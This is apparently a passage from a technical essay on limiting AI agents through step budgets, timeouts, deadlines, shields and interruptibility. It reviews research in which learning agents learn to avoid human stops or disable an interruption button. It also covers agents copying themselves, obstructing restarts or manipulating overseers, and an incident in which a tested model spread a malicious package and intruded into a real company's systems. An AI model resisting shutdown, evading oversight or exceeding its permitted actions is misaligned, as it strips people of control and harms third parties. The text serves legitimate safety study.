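A budget caps the total number of primitive steps an agent takes, however it groups them. With a budget of 100, the agent can make 100 single moves or run five 20-step options. Either way, its plans can't cover more than 100 steps, so saving them as ever longer options can't extend its reach past that limit.

The software has to count the steps inside every option, saved program and lower level. It also has to do something sensible when the budget runs out in the middle of an option. A kitchen robot that freezes while carrying hot oil may do more damage than one that finishes the trip. A designer can make the software refuse any option that might not finish in the remaining steps, but this requires a maximum length for each option. The earlier option that stops with probability 0.01 at each step has no maximum length, and it ends within 100 steps only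 about 63% of the time.

A budget also has to include waiting. In a Markov decision process, an agent that does nothing for a step still uses that step. Developers of language-model agents usually count only actions, so pauses between actions don't use up the budget. An agent that acts once a month could spread 100 actions over more than eight years.

A timeout caps the length of one option, which supplies the $k_{\max}$ in the bound on covered time. The stopping rule then depends on the option's history, and Sutton and colleagues call options of this kind semi-Markov. A timeout only requires a count of the option's own steps. If $k$ is that count, a fifty-step timeout replaces the stopping probability $\beta(s)$ with

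$$\beta(s, k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = 50 \\ \beta(s) & \text{if } k < 50 \end{cases}$$

The counter makes it harder for an agent to learn a model of the option. If an option always picks the same action in a given state and its stopping rule depends only on the state, an agent can improve its model of the option after every step, even a step it took while following a different option that picked the same action. Sutton and colleagues write that the only general method for semi-Markov options is to run the option to its end many times from each state and average the results. A designer could instead include the count in the state, but a 100-cell grid would then have 5,000 combinations of cell and count.

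An option's timeout doesn't limit the agent as a whole, because the agent can choose the same option again as soon as it ends. Two 50-step options in sequence also form an option that can last 100 steps, so every combined option needs its own timeout.

A shared clock sets one time, $D$, by which every level of the agent and every process it has started must end. A process that starts at time $t$ can run for at most $D - t$, and anything it starts has less time. In the earlier example, a timeout on the one-second call would not have affected the week-long task that the call started, but a shared one-hour clock would have ended that task within the hour.

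A limit on elapsed time works only if the software can end every process and each new process inherits the time that is left. Claude Code's seven-day limit on repeating tasks doesn't meet the second condition. Work that leaves the system, such as a request to a contractor, continues after time runs out. A time limit also doesn't restrict how much the agent does before then. At ten commands a second, an agent could run 36,000 commands in an hour.

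The same behaviour can break one of these limits and comply with another:

| What the agent does | Budget of 100 primitive steps | Timeout of 100 steps per option | Shared clock of one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one option for 1,000 steps in ten minutes | Stops the agent at step 100 | Ends the option at step 100, but the agent can start it again | No effect |
| Sends one command a day for fifty days | No effect unless waiting counts | No effect | Stops the agent after the first hour |
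| Makes one call that starts a week-long job | No effect unless the job's steps count | No effect if the call returns quickly | Ends the job if the software can reach it |

### When an agent interrupts itself

A timeout ends an option at a fixed point, whether or not that is a good moment to stop. An agent that interrupts its own options, as described earlier, chooses the moment itself. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value of continuing option $o$ from state $s$, and $V(s)$ the value of choosing again there. The agent switches whenever

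$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes. It needs 300 more steps to reach its goal if it finishes its current option, and 280 if it switches now. Continuing is worth −300 and switching is worth −280, so it switches.

Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that does this gets, on average, at least as much reward from every starting state as one that always finishes its options, and strictly more if there is any chance that a better choice will come up along the way. Suppose the agent may interrupt only its first option. If no better choice comes up, nothing changes. If one does, the agent switches to a future with a higher expected value. The same argument applies to each later option, so interrupting whenever it is worthwhile can't lower the expected total. The proof assumes that the agent knows the values correctly. An agent with poor estimates may abandon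 good options.

They tested interruption with an agent that crossed an open plane in moves of length 0.01. The agent had seven options, each of which led straight to a landmark and could start only within a certain distance of it. One landmark was at the goal. The best route that followed every option to its end took 600 steps. When the agent could interrupt options, it cut the corners between landmarks and took 474. The best route with single moves took 425, so interruption closed about 70% of the gap.

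In another test, the agent had to move a weight from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the weight to rest at position 1, and the other brought it to rest at position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. An agent that finished the first option had to slow the weight almost to a standstill and then speed it up again, and needed more than 200 steps in total. The interrupting agent switched to the second option while the weight was still moving and needed 121. In both tests, interruption took little extra computation, because the agent had already calculated the necessary values when it planned with the options.

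Interruption shortened these journeys because the agent's task was to finish as quickly as possible. The theorem is about reward, so it doesn't limit time. An agent with a different objective might break off a five-minute errand to start a three-hour one with more reward. If a person wants the agent to stop, this rule makes it stop only when stopping is worth more to the agent than continuing.

### Stops that come from outside

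Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study agents that a person can interrupt. An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time. When it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore walking time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

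Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the stop part of the agent's own behaviour instead of part of its environment. When a person presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as walking back inside. If its usual policy is $\pi$, it picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta_t I(s))\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

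Here $I(s)$ is 1 if a stop applies in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that a stop takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as it would if nobody ever stopped it again, no matter how often people have stopped it.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from its reward and the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, which may be one that a stop forced on it. If the best next action is worth 1, the forced one is worth 0, and stops occur half the time, Q-learning values the next state at 1 and Sarsa values it at 0.5. A Sarsa agent may therefore learn to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is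 safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where the agent earns the highest reward by taking a detour to step on a button that disables its interruption mechanism. Q-learning has no incentive to press the button, but Sarsa does, and so do policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. A simple modification can sometimes correct this incentive.

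A planner that predicts stops accurately also has a reason to avoid them. In another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with γ = 0.5, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step forever, which is worth 1.8, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step, which is worth 2 if nobody interferes. If people stop it there at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the stops into account therefore stays where nobody will stop it, while a safely interruptible agent moves anyway.

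Safe interruptibility makes stops less reliable while the agent is learning. If stops always took effect, the agent might never explore what lies beyond them, so the proof lets $\theta_t$ start below 1 and rise towards it. In one schedule that meets the conditions, a stop fails with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited the state and $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, a stop has a 10% chance of failing after 100 visits and a 1% chance after 10,000. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as erasing the only copy of an archive.

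Stops are more complicated when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives conditions that are enough for safe interruptibility when the agents observe one another's actions, but not when each learns only from its own. In the second case, an agent may treat a person's stopping of another agent as part of the environment and adapt to it. The agents then need to detect stops so that they can leave the affected experience out of their learning.

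Even when an agent doesn't resist, stopping it from outside depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. If the agent runs ten commands a second and a person takes five minutes to react, it will have run 3,000 commands by then.

### Checking an option before it runs

A shield is software that checks an agent's choices in advance and blocks or discourages those that might break a safety rule. A shield that checks one action at a time can miss dangers that take several steps to appear. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of a car accelerating towards a green light, which may be safe at the time but leave too little distance to stop when the light turns red.

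Their shield estimates the probability that an entire option will run without breaking a rule. If step $t$ of the option is safe with probability $p_t$ and the option lasts $T$ steps, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, p_0 \, p_1 \cdots p_{T-1} \right]$$

averaged over the different ways the option might go. An option with twenty steps that are each 99% safe has about an 82% chance of running safely throughout. The shield learns these estimates from experience, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. At each high-level decision, it multiplies the probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

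The check covers the whole option, however long it lasts. To guarantee that the estimates are well defined, Ascari and colleagues assume that every option ends within some maximum number of steps, which a timeout or a fixed episode length can ensure. The check doesn't cover what happens after the option ends, so a driving option that ends safely just before a crossing could pass even if the car is going too fast to stop at the next light.

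They tested the shield in a simulated city, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden zone or a cell with a pedestrian in it. Each option took the agent to the next junction in one direction. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose, so a late change of direction could fail. On this map, an agent that learned its safety estimates during training broke the rules 75% less often than an agent whose shield checked single actions. With estimates learned beforehand, the reduction was 98%.

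The larger map required a long detour. Agents that chose single actions, with or without a shield, never learned to reach the goal. Agents with the option-level shield did, and the version that learned its estimates during training had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options.

These results depend on correct safety rules and perfect sensors, and the researchers supplied the options. The shield makes unsafe options less likely without forbidding them. If two options are equally attractive and their estimated safety is 0.9 and 0.1, the agent still chooses the more dangerous one a tenth of the time. If every available option has an estimated safety of 0.1, the shield has no effect because rescaling restores the original probabilities.

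In this city, a violation happens as soon as the agent enters the wrong cell, so the shield gets a safety signal at every step. It would be harder to learn to avoid harms that appear a month after an option ends.

### Counting only the reward before a deadline

A deadline objective changes what an agent can gain, without restricting what it does. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise the money in a bank account until noon tomorrow, and after that the probability that the agent is off. Several independent clocks, such as those on satellites, could determine when noon is, so the agent would gain nothing by changing its own clock. In the takeover example from the first section, seizing control benefits the agent only after sixty days, so an agent with a one-day deadline gains nothing from it, even if one of its options lasts a hundred days.

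A deadline is fixed, while the window of a receding-horizon planner moves forward with every decision. With a deadline 100 days away, the takeover is at first worth more than obedience, but it is worth less once fewer than 60 days remain. The objective must also exclude any leaf value for the time after the deadline, because that would bring later reward back in.

The agent might still copy itself to other machines, since more copies could earn more money by noon. If the copies have the same objective, they have no reason to earn anything after noon. But if the designer writes the deadline as "for one day after starting" instead of a fixed time, every new copy gets another day, and a chain of copies could continue indefinitely.

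The instruction to be off after noon applies indefinitely. To make sure it stays off, an agent could destroy its hardware or obstruct people who want to restart it.

How short the deadline must be depends on what the agent can do, and a very capable agent might do great damage in a few hours. Even an agent that wants what people want does worse with a shorter horizon, because it uses up resources that people will need later. A short horizon makes an agent safer only when there is too little time for it to do much harm.

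The sealed-room agent from the first section combines a deadline with a physical barrier. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. At step $j$ of an episode with $m$ steps, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{j'}\right]$$

which contains no reward from later episodes. The agent and the person in the room exchange text, and the person also enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the person leaves early, the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

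The barrier is needed because a deadline doesn't restrict how the agent earns its reward. The agent with the bank account could break into other people's accounts before noon, whereas BoMAI gains nothing from influence outside the room.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent has to learn this, and that it could learn something else. Everything it has observed is consistent with its reward being either what the person types or the number that the computer stores. If it concludes that its reward is the stored number, it might try to trick the person into starting a process outside that later changes that number. The agent would then have a reason to influence the world after the episode ends.

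They address this by making the agent favour explanations that need little memory during an episode. An explanation that uses $\ell$ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is now a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate explanation needs extra memory if it includes a way for the agent's influence on the outside world to affect its reward for the episode. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent keeps returning to such explanations in the long run approaches 0 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

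The proof doesn't cover the agent's early behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, well before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will have learned that its reward ends when the door opens. The design is also far from practical, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the agent could blackmail the person by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. The agent would have no reason to prevent that damage because it doesn't care about the outside world. They reply that it could act only through the person, who could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room.

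### Effects that the agent doesn't aim at

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) calls an agent unambitious if no particular effect on the outside world helps it maximise its current reward. Like the robot arm with the archive, such an agent can still cause lasting harm, and it has no reason to avoid harm that comes after its deadline.

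Suppose an agent has two ways to finish a job before a deadline. The first earns 10.00 and causes no lasting harm. The second earns 10.01 and causes a chemical leak next month that does 1,000 worth of damage. The agent doesn't count the damage, so it chooses the second. If the damage reduced its reward and its deadline were two months away, it would choose the first.

To tell whether an agent steers towards an effect or merely causes it, we can ask what the agent would do if its action no longer had that effect. The agent would choose the same method even if that method caused no leak, so it merely causes the leak. In the takeover example, the agent seizes control only because this brings more reward later, so it steers towards control.

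A single primitive action can have effects that outlast a limit on elapsed time. To get a desk by five o'clock, an office agent could sign a lease with one click that binds its company for two years. The click would fit within any reasonable step or time limit. The agent could also email a contractor who starts digging next month. Shutting the agent down would cancel neither the lease nor the digging.

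Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which one of the company's models published a malicious package on a public registry. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware.

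The model was targeting a fictional company in the test and didn't know the security company existed when it published the package. But after the package ran on the scanner, the model used what it had obtained to get further into the security company's systems, believing they were part of the exercise.

A time limit on the test wouldn't have withdrawn the package. The registry's security systems removed it, which prevented further downloads but didn't undo what had already happened on the 15 systems. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

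Designers can put limits on some of the things an agent leaves behind. A company can give its agent passwords that expire after an hour and let it sign only leases that the company can cancel each month. But somebody has to notice the email to the contractor and call before the digging starts.
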